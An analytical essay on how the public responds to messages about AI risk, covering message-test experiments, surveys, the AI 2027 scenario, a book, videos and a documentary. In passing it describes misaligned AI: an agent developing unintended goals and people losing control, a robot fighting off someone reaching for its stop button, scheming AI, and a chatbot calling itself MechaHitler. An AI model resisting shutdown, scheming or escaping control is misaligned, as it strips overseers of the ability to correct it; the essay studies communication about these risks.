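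The explanation about death fits the results badly, because messages about weapons of mass destruction also involve death and they did better. The researchers' own example of a story that held the public's attention also involves a death, the suicide of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. The third explanation fits better, because a parent can picture such a tragedy happening at home.

The evidence that the jobs messages work is weaker than the ranking suggests. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. In an experiment reported by ScienceBlog, Americans read expert predictions that machines could soon replace software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses, but barely changed their expectations or the policies they wanted.

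Jobs also scored well below the top message in a British test. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different AI harms and measured how willing they were to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post by a technology founder, reports scores of 100 for environmental harm, 58 for jobs, 38 for harm to relationships and 14 for extinction. The top score of exactly 100 suggests the lab scaled the other scores relative to the highest. If so, 14 doesn't mean 14% of people were willing to act, and the real gaps could be large or small.

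Messages about extinction ranked last in both tests. The rankings of messages about jobs differed, perhaps because Trippenbach and colleagues did not test an environmental message, which might have ranked above jobs, or because Americans and Britons differ.

The British test also came closer to measuring action. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, though that total doesn't show which harm persuaded them. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, but this is a correlation, because the lab could control what people read but not how they felt. The lab's Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, lists the danger that messages that work in an experiment will fail outside it.

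### Whether extinction stories distract people

Some critics think talk of extinction does harm by drawing attention away from what AI is already doing. *Nature* made this argument in a 2023 editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the claim in three experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. All the participants were American except for 1,500 Britons in the second experiment.

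Researchers randomly assigned people to read five headlines with their opening lines, all on one subject, which was AI catastrophe, AI's present harms or its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the style the same across groups. Everyone then rated both existential and present risks. If stories about catastrophe distract people from present harms, those who read them should rate those harms lower than the control group does.

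The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings. The third study repeated questions from the first two.

| What people rated | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harm (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harm (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harm (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

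Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance and corrected for the number of tests, because three or four would look significant by chance even if none were true. After the correction, both figures in the top row are still clearly significant, as is the 0.18 below them. The extinction headlines therefore made people somewhat more worried about extinction, and there is no consistent sign that they made people less worried about present harms.

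The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the second study, which narrowly misses statistical significance after correction. If real, it would be a distraction effect. But the third study was larger, and its reported *p*-value implies that a true fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely.

The experiments are good evidence about individual readers but weaker evidence about the original complaint, which is often about governments, newspapers and funders. A person can rate both kinds of risk eight out of ten, but a parliament can't spend the same hour debating both. Reading a few headlines in one sitting is also little exposure compared with years of coverage.

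*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay from the side that worries about extinction, welcomed the finding but objected to Hoes announcing it with the phrase "sci-fi doom".

### Articles and videos about extinction

The Existential Risk Observatory has tested real news items instead of specially written messages. *Paper summary the effectiveness of AI existential risk* (Georgiadis) reports the first round, which consisted of ten surveys of 50 American or Dutch people each. The items included a video of Elon Musk's warnings and a 500-word article from Vox. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. About 40% either added AI to their list of the three most likely causes of extinction or moved it up the list. Videos worked better than articles.

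The Observatory's second round, in April 2023, tested seven items on 350 Americans, again 50 for each.

| Item | Added AI or ranked it higher | Rise in average estimate of extinction risk | Rise in concern (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Economist*, on how to stop AI going rogue | 52% | About 8 points | 1.5 |
| CNN, interview with Stuart Russell | 48% | 9 points | 1.5 |
| CNBC, interview with Gary Marcus | 48% | 9 points | 1.3 |
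| *Time*, article by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 points | 1.3 |
| *Time*, article by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy | No figure | About 4 points | 1.3 |
| Fox News, article on Geoffrey Hinton | About 30% | About 4 points | 0.9 |
| Fox News, video of the White House briefing | About 30% | About 8 points | 0.7 |

Yudkowsky's article, which calls for shutting down advanced AI altogether, raised the estimates most. So blunt talk of extinction can change people's minds, although raising someone's estimate is much easier than persuading them to join a protest.

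The Observatory had no control group in either round. Participants answered a question, watched or read something about AI and extinction, and then answered the same question again. Many could have guessed what the researchers hoped to see and answered accordingly. The results for the Fox News video make this seem likely. The video shows the briefing at which Peter Doocy's question about everyone dying got a laugh, yet its viewers raised their average estimate by about as much as readers of *The Economist* did. A few people with very large jumps may account for some of the increase, since the median moved less.

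The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets persuade people more. Over 80% of participants trusted the other outlets at least somewhat, compared with 55% and 62% for the two Fox items. But the items also differed in content, and with 50 people each, a gap of less than about 19 points between two shares could be chance. Fox might also do much better with its own audience than with these participants, who came from the website Prolific. According to a comment on the first round, Prolific users are unusually liberal and educated, and 74% of them chose Joe Biden over Donald Trump.

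### Fear, hope and an identifiable victim

Johanna's Oxford master's dissertation, *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, reports a better-controlled experiment. It randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three articles explained that powerful AI could cause catastrophe through misuse or by getting out of control. One focused on the danger, one on promising efforts to reduce it, and one moved from fear to hope.

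The frightening article raised people's sense of the risk most. After reading it, 9% of people called the existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. It also led to the most support for a six-month pause in AI development. All three articles increased support for a federal regulator. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three could easily be due to chance. Readers found the frightening article less credible, which offset part of its effect. Readers of the hopeful one were more likely to think that regulation would work.

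Johanna acknowledges that she tested many things without firm hypotheses and that, because she used only one article for each tone, something else about an article could explain its effect. Since every article covered both misuse and misalignment, her results also can't show which of the two worried people.

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment on stories with an identifiable victim. The most compelling story was about a victim of a nerve agent designed by an AI, even though it was the only invented story among real news reports. That story concerns misuse. An equally vivid and accurate story about misalignment is harder to write, because the harm comes from a training process and the reader has nobody to be angry with.

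Noah Wilson gave people a three-minute article on superintelligence based on an analogy by Ajeya Cotra, in which a child who has inherited a company must hire an adult to run it and can't tell the honest applicants from the schemers. Afterwards, 52% said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. This was a pilot, and people aren't very good at reporting how much their own views have changed.

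No experiment published in 2026 seems to have compared an explanation of misalignment, a vivid scenario and a story about misuse by randomly assigning people to one of the three. Field came close in a study of AI experts, who found Russell's explanation the most convincing of four texts but did not clearly become more worried. The doomsday reading that Hou and colleagues used changed some views, but it mixed several kinds of warning.

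### The Hugging Face story

After July 2026, campaigners had a real incident to describe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who registered their reactions with a dial as they listened. The firm held one round at the end of July and another in August.

In the first round, the script cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says people stopped seeing the future dangers as fearmongering.

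These tests weren't randomised. Different groups got different scripts a few weeks apart, and Engagious changed other lines as well, such as replacing the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. Still, it makes sense that a real break-in would persuade someone who distrusts the heads of AI companies.

The second script also made people talk about *2001*, *The Terminator*, *I, Robot*, *Mission: Impossible* and *Maximum Overdrive*, a film in which machines come to life and kill people. Engagious thinks this may be because the script acknowledged that the danger sounds like science fiction and Hollywood, which gave people a familiar reference point. The firm treats this as helpful, but Trippenbach and colleagues think such films give people the impression that an AI takeover belongs with "superhero villains" instead of serious policy.

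Either could be right about these groups. A participant who mentioned *2001* may have meant that HAL blocked the people who wanted to switch it off, which would show a decent grasp of the problem. One who mentioned *Maximum Overdrive* was probably thinking of lorries that kill people. The dials recorded how persuasive people found the script, and both participants could have turned theirs the same way.

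### Worry without understanding

In nearly all these tests, researchers asked whether people were more worried, thought extinction more likely, supported a pause or would sign a petition. They didn't ask people to explain how an AI system could do great harm without malice, so a message that made someone dread conscious robots would count as a success.

The Existential Risk Observatory counts "robots" as an answer about AI when it scores responses. If someone added "robots" to their list after reading Yudkowsky's article, the Observatory would record that the article had worked, regardless of what the person had taken from it.

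A reader of Georgiadis's summary thought that most people already have the idea that robots could become sentient and take over, so campaigners should tell them about the research instead. The Observatory replied that more than 90% of participants hadn't named AI or robots among their three most likely causes of extinction. But that shows only that people didn't expect a robot takeover. They could still have known the idea from films, and thought of it as soon as somebody told them that the danger was real.

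Campaigners may not mind if people support safety tests for AI for the wrong reason, since their signatures count the same. But worry based on the film version is easily dispelled. Someone who fears that chatbots will wake up and hate us can stop worrying on learning that chatbots probably feel nothing, which is no reason to stop worrying about badly learned goals. Nobody has tested whether people who understand the argument for misalignment stay worried for longer.

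### How long the effects last

Researchers took nearly all their measurements minutes after people finished reading. Georgiadis didn't follow up with participants, but cites earlier research in which about half of such an effect persisted. If that applied to her result, the rise of 6.8 points would shrink to 3.4. Some of the original rise may also have come from people giving the answer they thought she wanted. Unlike most experiments, a campaign can repeat its message, but other people, including AI companies, are sending messages too.

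The public also knew less about AI risk when the older results were collected. The Existential Risk Observatory found that the share of people who name AI as a risk without being prompted has risen from about 7% in December 2022 to 34%. An article that introduced the idea to readers in 2022 would probably change fewer answers now, because many people have already heard of it.

The ranking of themes could also have changed. Trippenbach and colleagues argued in 2025 that loss of control was hard to relate to because nothing like it had happened. They ran their survey nine months before the Hugging Face break-in, and Social Change Lab ran its survey four months before it, so neither survey shows how people respond to warnings about loss of control now that there is an example. The Engagious groups suggest that the example helps, but they met before Jacob Coxon's resignation in September and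 the public warnings that followed.

Extinction may still come last, because fewer people in ABC's October poll saw a high risk of extinction than of any other AI danger on the list. But the poll measured how likely people thought each danger was, and the British test had already shown that people don't always act on what worries them. Someone needs to run the message tests again to find out.

Even the trend before the break-in is unclear. The forum post cites a Seismic survey as evidence that concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years, and it presents the fall as a sign that talk of extinction is failing. But Trippenbach and colleagues, some of whom work at Seismic, wrote that concern was holding steady at around 60%, so the disputed fall is weak support for that conclusion.

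### What to say first

People who want to lead with nearer harms argue that it gets results. The forum post compares PauseAI's largest protest with a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, drew about 300 people in London in February 2026, while the petition got more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The comparison is a little unfair, because signing a petition takes a minute and a town council is easier to influence than the world's AI companies. But it does show that people will act on AI when they can see how it harms them and who could stop it.

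Trippenbach and colleagues also argue that rules made for nearer harms can later cover larger ones. For example, public anger about suicides linked to chatbots could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would also help against misalignment. The forum post cites Britain's Online Safety Act, a broad law that followed a campaign by the father of Molly Russell, a girl who died after seeing harmful material on social media.

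Both sources concede this might not work. Trippenbach and colleagues say a campaign could stall after a shallow win, such as an age limit on chatbots. The founder calls the overlap between the two kinds of rules the least proven part of the case. The overlap is especially small for data centres, because a company can satisfy the neighbours by building somewhere else and still train the same model.

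One objection to choosing messages by how well they test is that it can be dishonest. Campaigners who worry most about extinction but talk about electricity bills, because bills did better in a test, are misleading people about their own motives. People may also feel tricked when they find out. According to gu-log's *Andrew Ng Dissects the 'Anti-AI Coalition'* (2026), a second-hand summary, Ng already accuses opponents of AI of choosing which fears to raise by testing which ones persuade people, and notes that the extinction message failed in a British study.

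Some of the message testing looks rather like what he describes. Engagious planned to start with people's existing worries and then "harness that credibility to introduce catastrophic risks". But its script went on to name those risks, including AI that threatens people on its own, so listeners heard the whole case. Mentioning jobs before extinction is ordinary tact, and most people who fear extinction also dislike fraud and harm to children. The charge of dishonesty is much stronger against a campaign that never mentions its main reason for concern.

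The two camps also have different audiences in mind. The founder accepts that ControlAI won over more than a hundred British parliamentarians with a statement about extinction, but wants messages to the general public to focus on nearer harms. If Hoes and Gilardi are right, a campaign can talk about both, because hearing about extinction won't make people care less about nearer harms.

A message may not have to convince people about extinction to win support for some rules. In its first round, Engagious found that participants backed all six policies it described, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Those policies didn't include a ban on superintelligence, though, and people seem unlikely to want one because of worries about their jobs or water bills.

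Campaigners who start with nearer harms often hope that supporters will later come to worry about the larger danger of losing control of AI, much as some people give up meat for the climate and end up caring about the animals. Researchers could check this fairly easily by asking people who joined over a data centre or a chatbot what they think about loss of control a year after joining, but none of the tests followed anyone for that long.

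## What books, videos and films about AI risk have achieved

In message tests, researchers choose what people read and often pay them to finish it. Outside the tests, most people never choose to read a book about extinction. Since 2025, a few works have still found large audiences. Their makers know roughly how many people the works reached, but much less about what those people learned.

### How they explain the danger

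In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of the near future. In it, a company called OpenBrain trains AI agents to do its research. One of them, Agent-4, develops goals in training that its makers didn't intend, and they discover this. The scenario has two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing a Chinese rival and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and regains control.

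This is the misalignment argument in story form. Agent-4 does not hate anyone, and people lose without a war because they hand over more and more to systems they trust. The scenario still includes robots, though, and AI Futures Project's *AI 2027 Media, Reactions, Criticism* lists a complaint by Max Harms, an otherwise friendly critic, that it is "too into humanoid robots". The group replied to several of his other points but not to that one.

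The careers charity 80,000 Hours retold the scenario in a half-hour video for its YouTube channel, AI in Context. In *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (2025), the team attributes the video's success to cinematic visuals, a charming presenter, a story and an emotional ending. So the makers replaced the robot film's plot but kept much of its technique. Matt Reardon, a critic the team cites, objected that the video doesn't make an argument. This is a weakness because a viewer can follow a story about a misaligned AI without learning why training would produce one.

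The channel's next video was about a real case in which Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, called itself MechaHitler. Some commenters wanted someone to blame and refused to believe that training had produced this behavior without anyone intending it.

Robert Miles, who has explained AI safety on YouTube for about ten years, prefers thought experiments. In a video for the channel Computerphile, someone asks a robot for a cup of tea, then reaches for its stop button because a baby is in its way. The robot fights the person off because it can't make tea once it has stopped. The video shows a robot fighting a person, but for the same reason as in the off-switch example.

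In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) explain the theory, tell one possible extinction story and say what it would take to survive. According to the publisher's summary, a contest between people and a superintelligence "wouldn't even be close". Their account therefore has no evenly matched war, which skluug found the least realistic part of *The Terminator*.

In the 2026 documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, directors Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, who were both expecting children, ask the people who build and study AI what is coming. *"The AI Doc" Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer* (Silverstein, 2026) quotes Sam Altman's reply: "No, I'm not scared. I'm expecting in March." The cast list in Atom Tickets' *The AI Doc* includes Yoshua Bengio and Ajeya Cotra, who warn of catastrophe, and Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, who think such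 warnings distract from present harms.

RogerEbert.com's *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review* praises the film more for starting a conversation than for drawing conclusions. The reviewer reports that some people who study AI risk fear "their kids won't see high school". A quotation like that shows an audience how frightened some experts are without explaining how training could go wrong.

### How many people they reached

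The published figures measure different things. A forum post, *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*, gives the book's place on the bestseller list, and *The AI Doc*, on The Numbers, gives the film's takings.

| Work | Published figure | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, the scenario | Almost a million visitors in the first few weeks | How many of them read it |
| 80,000 Hours' video about *AI 2027* | 8.9 million views and 1.4 million hours by December 2025 | How many different people watched |
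| 80,000 Hours' video about Grok | 2.7 million views and 419,000 hours by December 2025 | How many different people watched |
| Robert Miles's own channel | 773,000 hours by September 2025 | His videos for Computerphile |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Seventh on the *New York Times* combined print and e-book nonfiction list | Copies sold |
| *The AI Doc* | $1,271,825 in North American cinemas | Streaming and other countries |

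Roughly 100,000 people saw *The AI Doc* in North American cinemas, assuming an average ticket price of about $12. Even if each of them watched for two hours, their total viewing time was only about a seventh of the time people have spent watching one free YouTube video.

A bestseller list only compares a book's sales with those of other books that week. *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* reports that producing and promoting the book cost far more than it earned, and that millions of people have viewed interviews with its authors. Many more people have probably heard Yudkowsky or Soares talk about the book than have read it.

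### The Harvard survey

Soares gave a talk about the book at Harvard on 11 March 2026, and the audience filled in a survey before and after. He and the moderator, the physicist Greg Kestin, wrote up the results themselves in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). The event included a 13-minute talk, 35 minutes of conversation and 13 minutes of audience questions. Kestin raised counterarguments, for example that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing.

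About 180 people came. The first survey was answered by 129 of them and the second by 113, and the researchers could match both sets of answers for 89 people. Attendees estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded, choosing one of seven ranges. They also rated their confidence in that estimate and said whether they agreed with the 2023 extinction statement.

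| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of the risk | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Median estimate | 50% | 70% |
| Put the risk at 40% or higher | 57% | 65% |
| Average confidence (1–5) | 2.72 | 3.02 |
| Very or completely confident | 17% | 28% |
| Agreed that the risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agreed | 73% | 85% |

The median makes the change look larger than it was. Because people chose ranges, the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one and 6 chose a lower one.

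People who had heard less about the subject beforehand moved more. The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing at all.

| Had heard or read about the arguments | People | Moved up | Stayed the same | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
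| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

The rise among people who had heard a little is unlikely to be due to chance. Nine of them changed their estimate, all upward, which would happen one time in 512 if rises and falls were equally likely. The fall among the experts comes from two people. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to appreciate the counterarguments, but admit the evidence is weak.

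Kestin and Soares asked about prior familiarity only after the talk, which may have created part of the pattern, because someone shaken by the talk might decide in hindsight that they had known little. Confidence also rose most among newcomers, by 0.8 points. Overall, people whose estimates rose more also tended to gain more confidence. They take this correlation as a sign that people really updated their beliefs, but an hour with a persuasive speaker could make listeners more confident whether or not he was right.

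The audience was very unusual. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book that predicts everyone's death, and 93% agreed with the extinction statement before Soares began, compared with 70% of American voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in earlier surveys. Only four of the 89 were undergraduates, so the audience didn't resemble the university's students either.

The study had no control group, so the change may have come from thinking about the question twice, or from wanting to agree with a speaker who was still in the room, rather than from the arguments. Forty people answered only the first survey. If they were unimpressed, the results from people who answered both surveys overstate the effect. Kestin and Soares didn't survey anyone again later, so the change could have faded within a week. They also didn't ask anyone to explain the argument.

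### What a dollar buys

In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025), Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen made what they believe is the first public attempt to estimate what outreach achieves for its cost. They have an interest in the result because Chen works at Manifund, which funds AI safety videos and, according to the version on its own site, may fund more.

They start from the minutes people spent watching, then multiply by three weights:

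quality-adjusted minutes = views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

The audience weight is 1 for a random person in the world and higher for people with more influence or useful skills. Fidelity is how well a video gets an important message across, compared with an average video by Robert Miles. Alignment runs from −1 to 1 and measures how close the message is to the one the donor wants to spread.

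For Miles himself, they estimated 31.6 million minutes of viewing, on the assumption that people watch a third of each video. They put the cost at $1 million, or $100,000 a year for ten years, and gave his audience a weight of 12. His fidelity is 1 because he is the yardstick. If his alignment is also 1, the highest possible value, the result is

31.6 million × 12 × 1 × 1 ÷ $1 million ≈ 379 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar

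Without the weights it would be about 32. All three weights are judgements, and the weight of 12 matters most here. Abramovitch set it that high after asking roughly 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched. Everyone named Miles first, and three people said they worked in AI safety because of him. But Abramovitch had met about 46 of the 50 at a San Francisco workspace and a social event, so their answers may be poor evidence of who watches Miles elsewhere.

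Miles replied under the forum version, titled *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, that he had received only about $300,000 in grants and that the total with his Computerphile videos was about 143.7 million minutes. The table shows how much these corrections change the result. The last row replaces Miles's audience weight with the 4 that Abramovitch gave Rational Animations, a channel of animated explanations.

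| Version | Minutes watched | Cost | Audience weight | Quality-adjusted minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 31.6 million | $1 million | 12 | 379 |
| Miles's viewing figure | 143.7 million | $1 million | 12 | 1,724 |
| Miles's viewing figure and grants | 143.7 million | $300,000 | 12 | 5,747 |
| The same with a lower audience weight | 143.7 million | $300,000 | 4 | 1,916 |

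Miles put the total underestimate at 12.5 to 14.8 times, depending on whether he counted videos he made before anyone funded him. The $1 million includes the value of his unpaid time, so it isn't simply a mistake.

Measuring minutes watched rather than views is also a choice. One commenter ranked the channels by views per dollar, which put Michaël Trazzi's TikTok clips first with 217, while Miles got 7. Abramovitch defended minutes by asking when anyone had last taken action because of a video shorter than a minute. The question is fair, but he has no data on how many people act after a longer video either. He also says the estimate shouldn't cause large shifts in funding.

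80,000 Hours is equally unsure of the value of its *AI 2027* video, which cost about 11 cents per hour watched, including staff time. The team thinks an hour of watching could be worth between a three-hundredth and a third of an hour spent reading the charity's website. The equivalent of an hour's reading therefore cost somewhere between 33 cents and $33.

### From viewers to changed minds

If a channel gets 10,000 views on each of ten videos, it may have reached 100,000 people once or the same 10,000 people ten times. The tenth video probably does less for a regular viewer than the first, but both count equally in the total.

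Many viewers also already agreed with the video's message. 80,000 Hours promoted it to the 500,000 subscribers of its newsletter, who had signed up to hear from a charity that worries about AI. The newsletter can't explain most of the 8.9 million views, and people became more likely to click on the video after YouTube began showing it to other people. Still, the team says it has no good data on who watches or whether they behave differently afterwards.

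Counting the actions viewers take would help measure what a video achieves, since a larger audience doesn't always lead to more action. According to Trazzi, a video by the channel Siliconversations that urged people to email their representatives got 80,000 views and led to 2,000 emails, or one for every 40 views. A collaboration between ControlAI and the much larger channel Rational Animations led to fewer emails. Trazzi thinks this is because Siliconversations spent the whole video asking for them.

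The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory has gone furthest in estimating how many people such work persuades. He says the group's media work has persuaded about 1.8 million people that AI is an existential risk. He multiplied readership figures, based mostly on newspaper circulation, by a 22% conversion rate from the group's own surveys. He concedes that the readership figures may be too high. The conversion rate is also a problem, because it comes from people who had agreed to read the article, which newspaper subscribers can skip.

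### Outreach, incidents and insiders

These works came out while AI was in the news, so a rise in worry afterwards could have several causes. The direct effect of even the biggest video was probably small. If each of its 8.9 million views had come from a different American adult, the viewers would be about 3% of the adult population. If a third of them had become newly worried, the share of American adults who were worried would have risen by about one percentage point.

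The polls are consistent with these works having a small effect. The video, the book and the film all came out between Pew's surveys of June 2025 and June 2026, and Pew's measure of general unease barely moved between the two. Quinnipiac's measure rose more, but it concerns harm in daily life, which isn't the main subject of any of these works.

The Hugging Face break-in and the insiders' warnings explain the alarm of autumn 2026 better than the books, videos and films do, since dozens of members of Congress reacted within days of Jacob Coxon's resignation. But most people in Engagious' August focus groups hadn't heard of the break-in. Much of the rise in worry also happened before 2026, so neither the works nor the incidents can explain all of it.

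Outreach may have mattered more indirectly, by giving journalists and politicians an explanation before they needed one. In December 2025 MIRI said that mainstream coverage now routinely mentioned rogue superintelligence, and that several members of Congress had told it the book influenced their thinking. It also said it was too early to assess the book's impact confidently. MIRI was asking for $6 million at the time. I can only guess at the effect of outreach without a survey that follows the same people over time and records what they watched and which news they heard.

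### Do they mislead people or make them despair?

A reader of the 80,000 Hours retrospective complained that the *AI 2027* video leaves out important caveats. The forecast depends heavily on its authors' intuitions, and critics say its modelling choices largely determine the result, whatever the data. The reader also cited a 2025 survey in which 76% of AI experts thought existing approaches were unlikely to lead to AGI.

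The AI Futures Project has accepted part of this criticism. One critic showed that its model would predict AGI within a few years even if it started from "a sloth with an abacus". The group admitted that it had built this part of the model in a "quick-and-dirty" way and should be clearer about how much depends on it. But it said that a separate forecast, which had influenced its views more, was much less affected.

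The title of AI 2027 refers to the single year the authors thought most likely for AGI, but some readers take it as the date by which they thought AGI more likely than not. To illustrate the difference, the authors give the example of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest, each with a 30% chance of delaying progress. None is likely enough to include in the story, but if they are independent, the chance that at least one delays progress is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a post to correct common misunderstandings of its forecasts.

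Getting the date wrong wouldn't refute the argument about learned goals, which applies equally to systems built in 2040. But a viewer who remembers only the year may decide in 2028 that the argument was false too.

The main criticism of the book is about its account of how AI would become dangerous. Clara Collier, reviewing it in *Asterisk Magazine*, wrote that its core story hasn't changed since 2008, although modern systems learn from human writing and may pick up human values from it. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee speaking for himself, replied that the type of AI never mattered much to the argument, because a system powerful enough to do what people want is very hard to make safe however it is built. He also said that the book's online supplement answers Collier's point. Another commenter objected that "very hard to make safe" is a much weaker claim than "everyone dies".

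Sabien is right that a wrong guess about technology doesn't refute the general argument. But what a system learns from human text could influence its goals, so the type of AI affects how likely the disaster is. Readers therefore have reason to want more than an analogy to justify the book's confidence.

The complaint about despair is harder to assess. Commenters called both 80,000 Hours videos fear-mongering, although 97.3% of the ratings on the *AI 2027* video were likes. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes a long-running dispute between people who think moderate language preserves access to government and industry, and MIRI, which thinks the public is tired of cautious messages and will respond to a blunt one. MIRI also says the situation isn't hopeless, because nobody has built superintelligence yet.

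No one seems to have measured whether these works leave people hopeless. At Harvard, participants' estimates of the risk rose, and more of them strongly agreed that it should be a global priority. People who had given up would probably not answer that way. But the participants answered within minutes, and people can feel that a risk matters without knowing what to do about it. 80,000 Hours says it wants its viewers to act on what they have learned but isn't sure how, while Siliconversations asked its viewers to write an email.
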